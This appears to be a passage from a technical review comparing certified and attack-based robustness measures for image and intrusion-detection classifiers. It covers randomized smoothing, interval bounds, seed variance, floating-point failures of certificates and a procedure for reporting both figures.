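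The paper's best average certified radius on CIFAR-10, 1.102, is less reliable. It comes from choosing a noise level separately for each image without certifying that choice, so the standard certificate does not apply.

In Nandy and colleagues' method, the label and the accuracy under attack come from the original network, while the certificate applies to a smoothed version with different averages. An attack could therefore change the original network's label within the certified radius without contradicting the certificate. Nandy and colleagues also say that their method provides both kinds of robustness with the same classifier, which is incorrect.

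### Interval bounds

Some certificates apply directly to an ordinary network, without noise or votes. Interval bound propagation (IBP) is the way to compute them that takes the least computation. From the range of values each pixel can take inside an ℓ∞ ball, it computes the range of every later value in the network.

Suppose the inputs to a layer have midpoints c and can move by at most w in either direction. If the layer multiplies its inputs by weights W and adds b, its outputs have midpoints Wc + b and can move by at most |W|w, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. Most networks then apply an activation function that never decreases, such as replacing negative values with zero, so applying the function to both ends of each range gives the new range. At the last layer, for each other label, the method calculates a lower limit on the correct label's score minus that label's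 score. If all these limits are positive, no perturbation in the ball can change the label.

The ranges are usually too wide because the method treats each value as if it could vary independently. Suppose an input between 0.9 and 1.1 passes unchanged through two units, and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The result is always 0, but interval arithmetic gives a range from −0.2 to 0.2. Later layers can magnify such errors.

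The same calculation gives an upper bound on the loss. An attack finds one perturbation, so its loss is at most the worst-case loss in the ball, and the interval loss is at least as high as the worst case:

attack loss ≤ worst-case loss ≤ interval loss.

Adversarial training minimises the left-hand side, while certified training makes the network easier to verify by minimising the right-hand side or a mixture of the two.

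*On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (De Palma, Durand and colleagues, 2024) first measured the interval loss of networks trained only on attacks. This loss was lower when the training attack took more steps. The researchers attribute this to multi-step attacks making networks more nearly linear around each image, which keeps the intervals narrower.

This agrees with the idea that stronger training attacks make a network easier to certify, but the effect was too small to produce certificates. In the main comparison, interval bounds certified 0.00% of test images at every perturbation budget for the networks trained with five-step and ten-step PGD. A tighter verification method might have certified some of these images.

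### Certified training judged by attacks

De Palma and colleagues then reversed the usual aim of certified training and tuned it for accuracy under AutoAttack. One of their methods, Exp-IBP, minimises

(attack loss)^(1 − α) · (interval loss)^α,

where α sets the weight on the interval loss. Another, ForwAbs, adds a cheaper penalty to the attack loss. It estimates the width of the final intervals with one extra pass through the network, using the absolute values of the weights.

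Both methods prevented catastrophic overfitting, the sudden collapse of robustness in single-step training. With plain FGSM training on CIFAR-10, accuracy under multi-step attacks fell to almost zero about halfway through training at a perturbation budget of 8/255, and within three passes through the data at 24/255. Penalising the interval bounds kept the networks robust at both budgets.

The next table gives results for a seven-layer network, averaged over five runs. In each cell, the first number is accuracy under AutoAttack and the second is accuracy certified by interval bounds. N-FGSM is a single-step attack with extra noise, and the ForwAbs runs also used this attack. "IBP alone" means training on the interval loss without any attack.

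| Training | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CIFAR-10, 16/255 | CIFAR-10, 24/255 | CIFAR-100, 24/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-FGSM | 37.8% / 0% | 7.1% / 0% | 0.2% / 0% | 0.0% / 0% |
| ForwAbs | 37.9% / 0% | 17.6% / 0% | 14.4% / 0.5% | 4.3% / 0% |
| PGD, 5 steps | 37.3% / 0% | 18.2% / 0% | 11.5% / 0% | 5.5% / 0% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 40.1% / 0% | 21.1% / 0% | 15.1% / 0% | 6.2% / 0% |
| IBP alone | 29.4% / 29.0% | 21.7% / 21.6% | 16.7% / 16.6% | 3.8% / 3.7% |

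Whether the two measures agree depends on the budget and the dataset. On CIFAR-10 at 24/255, IBP alone was best by both measures. At 8/255 it was the only method in the table with any certificates, but it was about 11 points worse than ten-step PGD under attack. At 16/255 its lead under attack was only 0.6 points, and the 95% confidence intervals overlapped. On CIFAR-100, ten-step PGD did much better under attack, although it had no certificates.

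These certified accuracies also depend heavily on how well each network suits the verifier. Only 0.4% of images are undecided for the network trained with IBP alone at 8/255, compared with 40.1% for the network trained with ten-step PGD. The PGD-trained network's true robust accuracy could therefore be anywhere from 0% to 40.1%, and the certificates do not show that it is less robust than the IBP-trained network.

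At 24/255 on CIFAR-10, adding the ForwAbs penalty to N-FGSM training raised AutoAttack accuracy from 0.2% to 14.4%, but certified accuracy reached only 0.5%. Reducing a bound on the loss can help training even when the bound is still far too large to prove robustness.

Certified training helped most with small networks, long training runs and large budgets. De Palma and colleagues found that Exp-IBP beat five-step PGD at all three CIFAR-10 budgets in this setting. On an 18-layer network, certified training beat five-step PGD on CIFAR-10 at 24/255, but at 12/255 it did much worse than it could have because the researchers had tuned it for the larger budget. Before training, the 18-layer network's interval loss was more than 10¹⁰ times that of the smaller networks, which helps explain the difference. The gains at large budgets also came with lower clean accuracy, and 16.7% accuracy under attack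 is not far above the 10% a classifier could get on CIFAR-10 by always giving the same label.

Earlier results were mixed too. De Palma and colleagues cite work from 2018 and 2024 in which certified training produced networks that withstood attacks better than adversarially trained ones in some settings, and work from 2023 that reached the opposite conclusion. They also tested published networks that other researchers had tuned for certified accuracy, and found them less robust to attacks than their own networks. The training settings that give the highest certified accuracy may not give the highest accuracy under attack.

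### Black-box attacks on smoothed classifiers

Maho, Furon and Le Merrer (2022), in *Randomized Smoothing Under Attack*, report the sharpest disagreement between the two measures for smoothed classifiers. They attacked classifiers on 200 random ImageNet images, using only the labels the classifiers returned. They tested an ordinary ResNet-50 with and without smoothing, a version trained on noisy images and smoothed with σ = 0.25, and an adversarially trained version. They smoothed the ordinary network with σ = 0.05, which reduced accuracy by 3%, and with σ = 0.15, which reduced it by 12%. They also varied the number of votes.

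The three attacks, HSJA, SurFree and RayS, could each make up to 2,000 queries per image. All three use binary search to locate a point where the label changes. They repeatedly test the midpoint between a correctly labelled image and a mislabelled one, and keep the half in which the label changes. HSJA then estimates the direction of the boundary from the labels of noisy copies, while SurFree relies on the boundary's geometry. RayS searches along straight lines and depends less on finding the boundary exactly.

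The shortest perturbations that these attacks found were at least 30 times as long as the certified radii. The settings that did best were also the reverse of those that certificates favour:

- Fewer votes made the classifiers harder to attack, whereas a large certificate needs many votes.
- More noise lowered accuracy without making the classifiers much harder to attack, whereas the largest possible certificate grows in proportion to σ.
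- The noise-trained network with σ = 0.25 had larger certified radii than the ordinary network with σ = 0.15, but about the same accuracy and the same resistance to attack. Against RayS, it did worse than the ordinary network without any smoothing.

One reason to doubt that fewer votes provide real protection is that they make the returned label random near the boundary. Binary search assumes that each point has a fixed label, so one noisy label can send it towards the wrong part of the line. Maho and colleagues themselves report that, with few votes, binary search found widely scattered points and HSJA sometimes crashed because all its noisy copies received the same label. RayS, which depends least on binary search, was least affected by the number of votes.

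The number of votes affects how reliably a finite vote reproduces the label of the smoothed classifier g, but it does not move g's boundary. For an image just inside the boundary, using fewer votes makes a wrong label more likely. An attacker who wants the vote to be wrong at least 80% of the time must go slightly beyond the boundary, by about 0.016 for a linear classifier with 100 votes and σ = 0.15. Maho and colleagues likewise found that requiring 80% success made the perturbations only slightly longer.

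White-box evidence also suggests that the attacks missed much closer adversarial examples. In the ImageNet test by Cohen and colleagues, an attack with access to the network's gradients succeeded within twice the certified radius on 53% of images. Their classifier used the same noise level and kind of training as the noise-trained network here. If the images in the two experiments were similar, many of the distances Maho and colleagues measured were much longer than those to the nearest adversarial examples.

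The ratio is also large partly because the certified radii are small. At σ = 0.05, even 100,000 unanimous votes give a certified radius of only 0.19. These attacks needed perturbations of some length to change even the undefended network's label, and dividing such a length by a very small radius gives a large ratio.

Smoothing may still have moved the boundary on some images. Maho and colleagues took an adversarial example for the base classifier f and continued in the same direction. The label from the smoothed classifier g changed only after a further distance of about 4.0. An attack on f may therefore fail against g, but g's label could change at a shorter distance in another direction.

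The experiment shows that a small, random vote can hinder an attacker who sees only labels and is limited to 2,000 queries, but not that fewer votes or less noise make g more robust. It therefore gives little reason to reject the ranking by certificates.

### Three smoothed architectures

*KAN-Robust-Bench* (Meymani and Razavi-Far, 2026) compares three image classifiers built from Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, which learn the shape of their activation functions. It trains each one with Gaussian noise of σ = 0.25 and tests it on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. The next table shows certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 8/255, accuracy under ten-step PGD at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, and accuracy under the Carlini–Wagner (C&W) attack, which searches for a small ℓ2 perturbation.

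| Dataset | Model | Certified | PGD | C&W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PoolKANNeXt | 79.8% | 11.8% | 23.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | KAN-Mixers | 65.5% | 25.2% | 25.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | KANICE | 59.0% | 34.6% | 20.6% |
| SVHN | PoolKANNeXt | 92.1% | 43.6% | 67.5% |
| SVHN | KANICE | 91.9% | 51.4% | 51.3% |
| SVHN | KAN-Mixers | 90.0% | 56.3% | 72.6% |

On both datasets, the models' order under PGD is the exact reverse of their certified order. The two columns describe very different perturbations, so this reversal is not strong evidence that the measures disagree. An ℓ2 radius of 8/255 is about 0.03, while the ℓ∞ ball of the same radius contains perturbations with an ℓ2 length of 1.74. The C&W attack uses ℓ2, as the certificate does, but its order matches neither the certified order nor the PGD order.

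Meymani and Razavi-Far also attacked the smoothed classifier g indirectly, using perturbations generated from the gradients of the base classifier f. The ranking may therefore show how well each architecture's perturbations transfer from f to g.

A more basic problem is that the reported radii are too large to be valid certificates at the usual failure rate of α = 0.001. With σ = 0.25, the benchmark's 64 votes can certify a radius of at most about 0.32, but the paper reports mean radii from 0.46 to 1.18. The highest exceeds even the maximum of 0.95 for 100,000 votes. The reversal is a good reason to run a matched test, but it does not show that valid certificates and direct attacks would disagree.

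### Rankings by average certified radius

Researchers often reduce a certified accuracy curve to one number, the average certified radius, and rank models by it. Sun and colleagues reviewed 13 papers on smoothing from major conferences between 2020 and 2024. Seven of those papers claimed the best results based on this average but did not improve certified accuracy at every radius.

The average can prefer a useless classifier. Suppose a test set has two equally common classes and σ = 1. Classifier A always returns the same label, so it is right on half of the images, with p_A = 1. Classifier B is right on every image, with p_A = 0.9. Sun and colleagues calculated their average certified radii with different numbers of votes:

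| Votes per image | A, always the same label | B, correct on every image |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

The ranking changes twice, although the classifiers stay the same. Beyond 200 votes, A always has the larger average, which grows without limit as the number of votes increases. With enough votes, however, B has 100% certified accuracy at radius 1.0 and A has 50%. An attack at that radius would also leave B with 100% accuracy and A with 50%. Certified and empirical robustness therefore agree here, and the disagreement comes entirely from the averaging.

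Real training methods show a milder form of the same problem. The next table gives CIFAR-10 results at σ = 0.5 for Gaussian training and for the method that Sun and colleagues designed to favour easy images.

| Training | Average certified radius | Radius 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.562 | 68.7% | 57.6% | 45.7% | 23.7% | 4.8% |
| Focused on easy images | 0.760 | 59.3% | 54.8% | 49.6% | 38.9% | 23.0% |

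The method has a much larger average radius and certifies more images at radius 0.5 and above, but Gaussian training certifies more images against perturbations of length 0.25. Sun and colleagues report only certified results, so either network could be more accurate under attack at that radius. Accuracy under attack counts each image once, whereas the average radius keeps rising as an image's certified radius grows beyond 0.25.

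Part of the increase came from removing hard images from the training set. In a separate test at σ = 0.5, this alone raised the average radius from 0.525 to 0.627 and clean accuracy from 65.7% to 68.4%. At σ = 1.0, however, clean accuracy fell from 51.5% to 46.8%. Concentrating on easy images can therefore lower clean accuracy, but does not always, and whether it has cannot be determined from a change in the average radius.

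Sun and colleagues suggest comparing models by their whole distribution of p_A. If one model has a larger share of correctly labelled images above every value of p_A from 0.5 to 1, then at a given noise level it has higher certified accuracy at every radius, regardless of the number of votes. When the distributions cross, the better model depends on the radius.

### Random seeds

A ranking is also meaningful only if the models differ by more than chance in training would produce. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten small networks on MNIST digits with identical settings except for the random seed, which determines chance elements such as the initial weights. They did the same with networks that detect frost in images of the surface of Mars. They tried to verify each network on 100 test images, using a leading verifier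 with a five-minute limit per image.

The MNIST networks' accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.057 percentage points, but the share of images verified at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.007 averaged 54.3%, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points. For the Mars networks, the standard deviation of the verified share reached 11.8 points. Le and Cao compared these figures with the largest gains in certified accuracy they found in 11 papers. These gains ranged from 2.04 to 9.85 points, and none of the papers reported confidence intervals.

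The choice of radius makes the MNIST figure look especially large. The average share of verified images fell from 81.6% at radius 0.006 to 22.3% at 0.008, or about 30 percentage points per 0.001. When the share falls this steeply, networks whose typical radii differ by only 0.001 can have very different certified accuracies at a fixed radius.

These networks also had no robust training. De Palma and colleagues' results suggest that training for certification can make the outcome much more stable. Over five runs on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, IBP alone had a certified accuracy of 29.0%, with a 95% confidence interval of ±1.0 points, which implies a standard deviation of about one point. In the same comparison, some N-FGSM runs at 16/255 collapsed, and accuracy under attack varied far more, with an interval of 7.1% ± 11.4 points. The choice of seed can therefore affect either measure, by an amount that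 depends strongly on the training method.

Choosing the best seed does not reliably solve the problem. Le and Cao split their 100 images into two halves and checked whether the networks with more verified images in one half also had more in the other. The correlation was at least 0.97 on MNIST, but on the Mars images it ranged from 0.31 to 0.83. They did not attack the networks, so it is unknown whether a seed that does well on certificates also does well under attack.

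For smoothed classifiers, this makes small differences between training methods uncertain. For example, the two best methods that Sun and colleagues tested at σ = 0.5 had average radii of 0.757 and 0.760. Gains as large as SmoothAdv's 20 points at radius 0.75 are less uncertain, unless smoothed networks vary as much as these untreated ones.

### Correlation across many models

To test directly whether the two measures rank smoothed classifiers alike, one could certify and attack a large set of them at the same ℓ2 radius and calculate the correlation between the measures. No published study appears to have done this, so the claim that the rankings are alike is based on comparisons of a few models at a time.

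The nearest substitute concerns ordinary networks. Li, Chen and Ho (2023), in *GREAT Score*, ranked 17 CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench by a score that requires no attack. They generated 500 artificial images and calculated, for each one,

√(π/2) · max( probability of the correct label − highest other probability, 0 ).

They then compared the average score with each model's published accuracy under AutoAttack at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5. They measured agreement with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. The correlation was 0.66, and 0.8 for five ImageNet models. When they ran AutoAttack on the artificial CIFAR-10 images used to compute the score, the correlation was only 0.37.

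Li and colleagues raised the correlation from 0.66 to 0.90 by adjusting how the networks convert their raw scores into probabilities. They chose the adjustment that produced the closest match to the ranking from a C&W attack, so the higher correlation is not independent evidence that an attack-free measure can predict attack results.

The study describes the score as a certified radius, but it cannot be one for an arbitrary network. Multiplying all of a network's raw outputs by a large number changes no labels, so every adversarial example still works. But it pushes the probabilities towards 0 and 1, so the formula gives a radius of about 1.25 for almost every correctly labelled image. For four of the 17 networks, the perturbations found by the C&W attack were shorter than this on average, with a mean length below 1.2. The study therefore shows that a network's confidence is related to its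 accuracy under attack, rather than a correlation between certificates and attacks.

Even a single measure ranks models somewhat differently when the radius or the test images change, which gives an idea of how much agreement to expect between the two measures. Li and colleagues ranked the CIFAR-10 models by AutoAttack accuracy at radius 0.3 and again at 0.7, and the correlation between the two rankings was 0.95. On ImageNet, rankings based on random samples of 10,000 test images had an average correlation of 0.91 with the ranking based on all 50,000.

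## Reporting both figures and checking what they support

Certified accuracy and accuracy under attack are lower and upper bounds on the same quantity only if they describe the same classifier, inputs, norm and radius. Mismatches are easy to miss when the two percentages come from separate experiments. An evaluator can avoid most of them by running both tests on every test input and grouping the inputs by outcome.

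### A reporting procedure

1. Fix the classifier, including the weights of the base classifier f, the noise level σ and every processing step between the input and the label.
2. Choose the test inputs before seeing any results, either the whole test set or a random sample, and use them for both tests.
3. Choose a norm and several radii, and state the scale of the input values.
4. Run CERTIFY on each input and record the label and the certified radius.
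5. For each radius r, attack the smoothed classifier g within distance r of each input. Include the certified inputs, because a success on one of them reveals a mistake. A perturbation that succeeds at one radius also counts at every larger radius.
6. Choose the final altered input first, then label it with PREDICT, using fresh noise.
7. At each radius, sort the inputs into the three groups below.

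- Certified inputs have the correct label and a certified radius of at least r.
- Broken inputs get a wrong label from PREDICT, either as they are or after a change of length at most r.
- Undecided inputs are all the others.

Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that are certified, and accuracy under attack is 100% minus the share that the attack breaks. When both are plotted against the radius, the gap between the curves is the undecided share, meaning the inputs that are neither certified nor broken. The report should also give this share as a number. With 500 test images, an undecided share of 12% has a margin of error of about three points.

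An abstention by PREDICT doesn't by itself establish which label g assigns to an input. An attacker can force abstentions without changing g's label, so the report should also give the share of inputs on which PREDICT abstains under attack. Users who need an answer every time can count those abstentions as failures.

The report should state these settings:

| Setting | Common starting value | Effect of a poor choice |
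|---|---|---|
| Noise level (σ) | 0.25, 0.50 or 1.00 | Changing σ between the tests changes the classifier |
| Failure rate (α) | 0.001 | A larger value allows more false certificates |
| Vote samples (n) | 100,000 | Too few lower the certified accuracy |
| Gradient samples (m) | 128 | Too few weaken the attack |
| Attack steps (T) | 20 | Too few weaken the attack |
| Attack budget (ε) | The radius r | A budget above r makes the upper limit invalid |

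The values of m and T are only starting points. The evaluator should raise each until accuracy under attack stops falling, and report the results of that test along with the step length and the number of restarts.

The whole procedure should be repeated on several networks trained with different random seeds, because the seed alone can change either figure by several points. Certifying 500 CIFAR-10 images takes about two hours per network at the 15 seconds per image that Cohen and colleagues needed. Training settings should be chosen using images outside the test set.

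### A worked check on network intrusion detection

*Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* shows how much these details matter. The study fine-tuned language models to classify a network connection as normal or as a type of attack from its features, written as text. It added noise only to features that an attacker controls directly, such as port numbers and packet sizes, and the certificates cover only changes to those features. The CIC-IDS-2018 dataset has 14 such features and HIKARI-2021 has 25.

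In the study, accuracy under attack exceeds certified accuracy in every comparison, but the two figures use different denominators and norms. The next table adds two columns that correct for these differences.

| Dataset and budget | Under attack, as reported | Under attack, estimated share of all inputs | Certified at an ℓ2 radius equal to the budget | Certified for the whole ℓ∞ ball |
|---|---|---|---|---|
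| CIC-IDS-2018, 0.05 | 91.4% | 72% | 67.5% | 55.0% |
| CIC-IDS-2018, 0.15 | 91.4% | 72% | 59.4% | 0% |
| HIKARI-2021, 0.05 | 98.4% | 87% | 81.7% | 65.0% |
| HIKARI-2021, 0.15 | 100.0% | 88% | 70.0% | 0% |

The third column corrects the denominator by estimating empirical accuracy as a share of all inputs. Without an attack, the smoothed classifiers were right on 79% of the CIC inputs and 88% of the HIKARI inputs. The estimates are the reported figures multiplied by these shares, on the assumption that accuracy without an attack was the same in the attack test. At a budget of 0.05, the lead of empirical over certified accuracy shrinks from 24 points to about 5 on CIC and from 17 to about 5 on HIKARI. According to the study, the different denominators partly explain the ordering.

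The last column corrects for the norm. At a budget of 0.05, the attack's perturbations could have an ℓ2 length of up to 0.187 on CIC and 0.25 on HIKARI. The study separately reports certified accuracy of 55.0% and 65.0% at those radii. At a budget of 0.15, the required radii are 0.56 and 0.75. With σ = 0.25 and 200 votes, CERTIFY cannot return a radius above 0.456, so it cannot certify any input at either radius. Reaching 0.75 would take more than 5,000 votes, even if they all agreed.

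With both corrections, true robust accuracy at a budget of 0.05 is between 55% and roughly 72% on CIC, and between 65% and roughly 87% on HIKARI. The upper limits are probably too high, because the study transferred its perturbations from another model, a set of decision trees. On HIKARI, accuracy rose from 98.4% to 100% when the budget tripled, even though a larger budget allows every perturbation that a smaller one does. On CIC, tripling the budget made no difference. Either the attack made poor use of its budget or random variation in the 20-vote majority changed some of the results.

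The study's test with 1,000 votes gives little support for its view that the wide margin came from certifying with only 200 votes. At radius 0.05, the additional votes raised certified accuracy by 0.6 points on CIC and 4.1 on HIKARI. The different denominators account for about 19 points of the margin on CIC and about 12 on HIKARI.

The comparison shows that smoothing made this attack less successful, by 2.4 to 10.5 points, and that the attack produced no evidence against the certificates. It doesn't show that the certificates are correct, because a weak attack would also miss a faulty one. A better test would attack the smoothed language model itself within the certified ℓ2 ball. The model reads the features as text, so the attacker could not follow gradients directly back to the feature values, and an attack that uses only the returned labels would be easier to apply. More inputs and seeds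 would also help, since the study certified 160 CIC inputs and 120 HIKARI inputs with one training seed.

### When an attack succeeds inside a certified radius

When an attack succeeds within an input's certified radius, the easiest explanation to check is random error in the vote on the altered input. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein, 2022) reported such adversarial examples for a smoothed classifier of handwritten zeros and ones. With σ = 7, the attack succeeded on 21.11% of the certified images using 100 votes, but on only 4.79% using 10,000. With σ = 1, the rates were 0.24% and 0.05%. More votes enlarge the certified radii and give an attacker more room, so if the violations were real, they should not become so much rarer.

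In *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, Voráček and Hein (2022) could not reproduce these attacks on smoothing. They suggested this was because Jin and colleagues accepted a simple majority for the wrong label and tried many altered versions of each image. If the correct label's true share of the vote is 60%, it loses a vote of 100 about 1.7% of the time, so 1,000 altered images would produce about 17 false successes. An evaluator should retest the chosen image with PREDICT and many fresh votes. If several candidates are retested, the failure rate α has to be divided among them.

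If the label is still wrong, the certificate may be one of the few false ones that α allows. Running CERTIFY again with fresh noise will almost always correct the error. With 100,000 votes, an unlucky sample usually overstates the radius only slightly, so an adversarial example at half the certified radius probably has another cause.

The evaluator should next recompute the length of the perturbation using the certificate's norm and pixel scale. Saving an attacked image as an ordinary image file can also push it outside the ball, because rounding to 256 levels can move a CIFAR-10 image by up to 0.11.

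Coding errors are harder to find. The theorem requires f to treat each noisy copy independently of the others. Voráček and Hein give the example of a classifier that returns one label for its first million calls and another afterwards. It could receive a large certificate just before its answer changes. A real network can break the same rule if its batch normalisation layers are left in training mode, because each output then depends on the other images in the batch. Khilji and colleagues showed that filtering out some noisy copies without counting them can also produce false certificates.

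A two-class linear classifier is a good test of the code. Its exact robust radius at an input is the distance from that input to the decision boundary, and with enough votes CERTIFY should return a slightly smaller value. If CERTIFY returns more than the exact radius on more than about one input in a thousand, something is wrong.

### Rounding errors

The proof behind the certificate assumes exact arithmetic, but computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits and round the result of each addition. Rounding can leave a trace of the original pixel value in its noisy copy. Voráček and Hein built a classifier that detects this trace. For a fixed number a = 210/255, it returns 1 if

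(z − a) + a = z

in computer arithmetic, and 0 otherwise. In exact arithmetic, the equation holds for every z. On a computer, it held for essentially all noisy copies of a but for only 46% of noisy copies of 0. With σ = 0.5 and 100,000 votes, the standard procedure certified a radius of 1.26 around a, although the smoothed label at 0, only 0.82 away, was different.

The effect is stronger in images because a classifier can check every pixel value. Voráček and Hein estimated that, for a typical CIFAR-10 image, they could find another that differs by at most 2/255 in each value and shares almost none of its possible noisy copies, although the certificate depends on that overlap. The probability that a noisy copy of the first could also come from the second was about 2 in 10 million. They used this to build a classifier with 100% certified accuracy at radius 3 on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, sorted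 into two classes, even though every image had an adversarial example within distance 1. A dishonest company could combine such a classifier with an ordinary network to obtain impressive certificates on a known test set.

Their remedy replaces the rounded noise with whole numbers:

1. Store pixel values as whole numbers from 0 to 255.
2. Calculate, to very high precision, the probability that Gaussian noise would round to each whole number.
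3. Draw the noise from these probabilities using random 64-bit integers.
4. Add the noise to the pixel values, which causes no rounding error with whole numbers, and limit the result to a fixed range.
5. Run f on the result and count the votes as usual.

The radius theorem still applies because rounding to whole numbers becomes part of the base classifier. In the example above, the corrected procedure certifies a radius of 0.6, which is smaller than the distance to the other label.

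The corrected method took 9.87 seconds to certify a CIFAR-10 image when it used the same noise for every image, and 31.70 seconds when it drew new noise for each. The standard method took 9.82 seconds. Reusing the noise leaves each certificate valid, but errors on different images are no longer independent. On 500 CIFAR-10 images, the two methods' certified accuracies for a network from Salman and colleagues differed by at most 0.4 points. Rounding is therefore an unlikely explanation for a failed certificate on an ordinary network, but the corrected method adds so little time when noise is reused that there is good reason to use it if the model's supplier has an incentive to cheat.

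Certificates that don't use smoothing can also fail because of rounding. In one example from Jin and colleagues, the computed radius for a linear classifier was 333.6087764918925, but a perturbation with a measured length of 333.6087764918924 changed the label. Their attack on linear classifiers of handwritten digits succeeded for up to 23.24% of images, but for at most 0.16% when they used a guaranteed upper limit on the perturbation's length. Most of the apparent violations therefore depended on rounding in the measured length.

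Subtracting a small safety margin from the radius doesn't reliably solve the problem, because the error depends on the model and the data. Jin and colleagues instead replace each number with an interval certain to contain the exact value, and report the lower end of the radius's interval. This stopped all their attacks on random linear classifiers.

*A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) describes a more serious failure. An existing certifier calculated a bound on how fast a network's output could change. It rounded this bound down to 0 and so certified every input at every radius, whereas a calculation with exact fractions gave a tiny but positive bound. Developers can also compare their code with a certifier formally proved correct, as *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) did for three image models.

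### What a certificate guarantees about one input

Even a correct certificate gives only a distance within which the label cannot change. Cullen and colleagues argue that calling this the distance to the nearest adversarial example is misleading, because it assumes the label is right and nobody has already altered the input. With σ = 0.5, their constant classifier, described earlier, would receive a certified radius of about 0.34 for every input, including those it mislabels and those someone has attacked.

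The size of a certificate doesn't reliably indicate an attack. Attacked inputs may tend to have smaller radii because they are close to a decision boundary, but Cullen and colleagues point out that no theorem guarantees this. In the SmoothMix experiments, strongly attacked images tended to have larger certificates than the originals. Cullen and colleagues consider a missing certificate the only reliable information for a user to act on, but even that is weak evidence of an attack because CERTIFY also abstains on many unaltered images.

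Cullen and colleagues also worry that the word "guarantee" will lead companies to neglect other security measures. They recommend showing certificates only to trusted users, because an attacker can use them to search for adversarial examples. Their concerns about how people will interpret certificates are reasonable, but the paper includes no user study showing how common such mistakes are.

Mangal, Leino and colleagues defend certification with two theorems in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023). The first concerns accuracy on new inputs from the same source as the test set. It assumes that inputs with different true labels are at least 2ε apart and that a change of up to ε never alters the true label. Under these conditions, no attacker limited to changes of up to ε can reduce accuracy below the certified accuracy, a guarantee that accuracy under attack does not provide.

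The second theorem applies to a single input after deployment. Suppose the system receives an input x with a certified radius of at least ε, and any attacker could have moved it by at most ε. The original input is then within the certified ball around x, so the classifier gives both the same label and any attack did not change the prediction.

This is compatible with the objection from Cullen and colleagues. The theorem compares the label of the received input with the label of the original, and both labels may be wrong. The constant classifier satisfies the theorem because no attack changes its answer. Cullen and colleagues accept that the label cannot change if the attacker stays within a known limit. The practical disagreement is over whether anyone deploying a model can know that limit.

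In some applications, the limit on an attacker's changes is only an assumption. An intruder who controls a port number or packet size can set it to any permitted value, even if that changes it by more than 0.05 on a normalised scale. Cullen and colleagues add that an attacker may choose another norm, or rotate an image instead of changing its pixels slightly. Mangal and colleagues reply that resistance to small ℓp changes is a minimum requirement, and that the same methods can be adapted to rotations by limiting the angle. They also argue that nobody can define similar images in general precisely enough to prove anything about them. If a second network judged similarity, an attacker could fool both networks at once. These are good reasons to require ℓp robustness, but they do not make it sufficient for security.

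A system can use the second theorem by rejecting every input whose certified radius is below ε. This rule prevents some errors but also rejects some correctly labelled inputs. An attack of length ε can reduce the certified radius by up to ε, so an original image needs a radius of about 2ε to guarantee that it passes the check after an attack.

The SmoothAdv network with σ = 0.50 described earlier certified 64% of images at radius 0, 49% at 0.5 and 34% at 1.0. Without the check, at least 49% of images keep the correct label under any attack of size up to ε = 0.5, and up to 51% may receive a wrong one. With the check, at least about 34% are accepted with the correct label. At most 36% are accepted with a wrong label, because this can happen only to images that g already mislabels without an attack. An attacker can still make the system reject many of the rest.

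Mangal and colleagues consider smoothing too slow for checks during deployment and prefer networks with a built-in limit on how fast their outputs can change. Voráček's method can often stop after a few hundred votes, which makes the check much faster for smoothed classifiers but still far slower than a single run of the network.

### Claims that each figure supports

Both figures are measured on a test sample, which limits what they can establish about future inputs. Mangal and colleagues suggest using Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far a sample average is likely to be from the true average. If certified accuracy is 49% on 500 randomly chosen images, the inequality implies, with 95% confidence, that it is at least 43.5% on new images from the same source. With 10,000 images, the lower limit would be 47.8%. These limits don't apply if the deployed system receives a different kind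 of image, and they don't account for the small failure rate of the certificates.

| Claim about a deployed model | Evidence that supports it |
|---|---|
| At least this share of similar inputs keeps the correct label under any change up to r | Certified accuracy at r, allowing for sampling error |
| At most this share does | Accuracy under an attack within r, allowing for sampling error |
| Model A is more robust than model B at r | A's certified accuracy exceeds B's accuracy under attack by more than the sampling error |
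| An attack did not change the label of this input | A certificate for the received input, with a radius at least as large as the attacker's known limit |
| The label of this input is correct | Neither figure |
| Nobody has altered this input | Neither figure |
| The model resists rotations, stickers or changes larger than r | Neither figure; each needs its own test or certificate |
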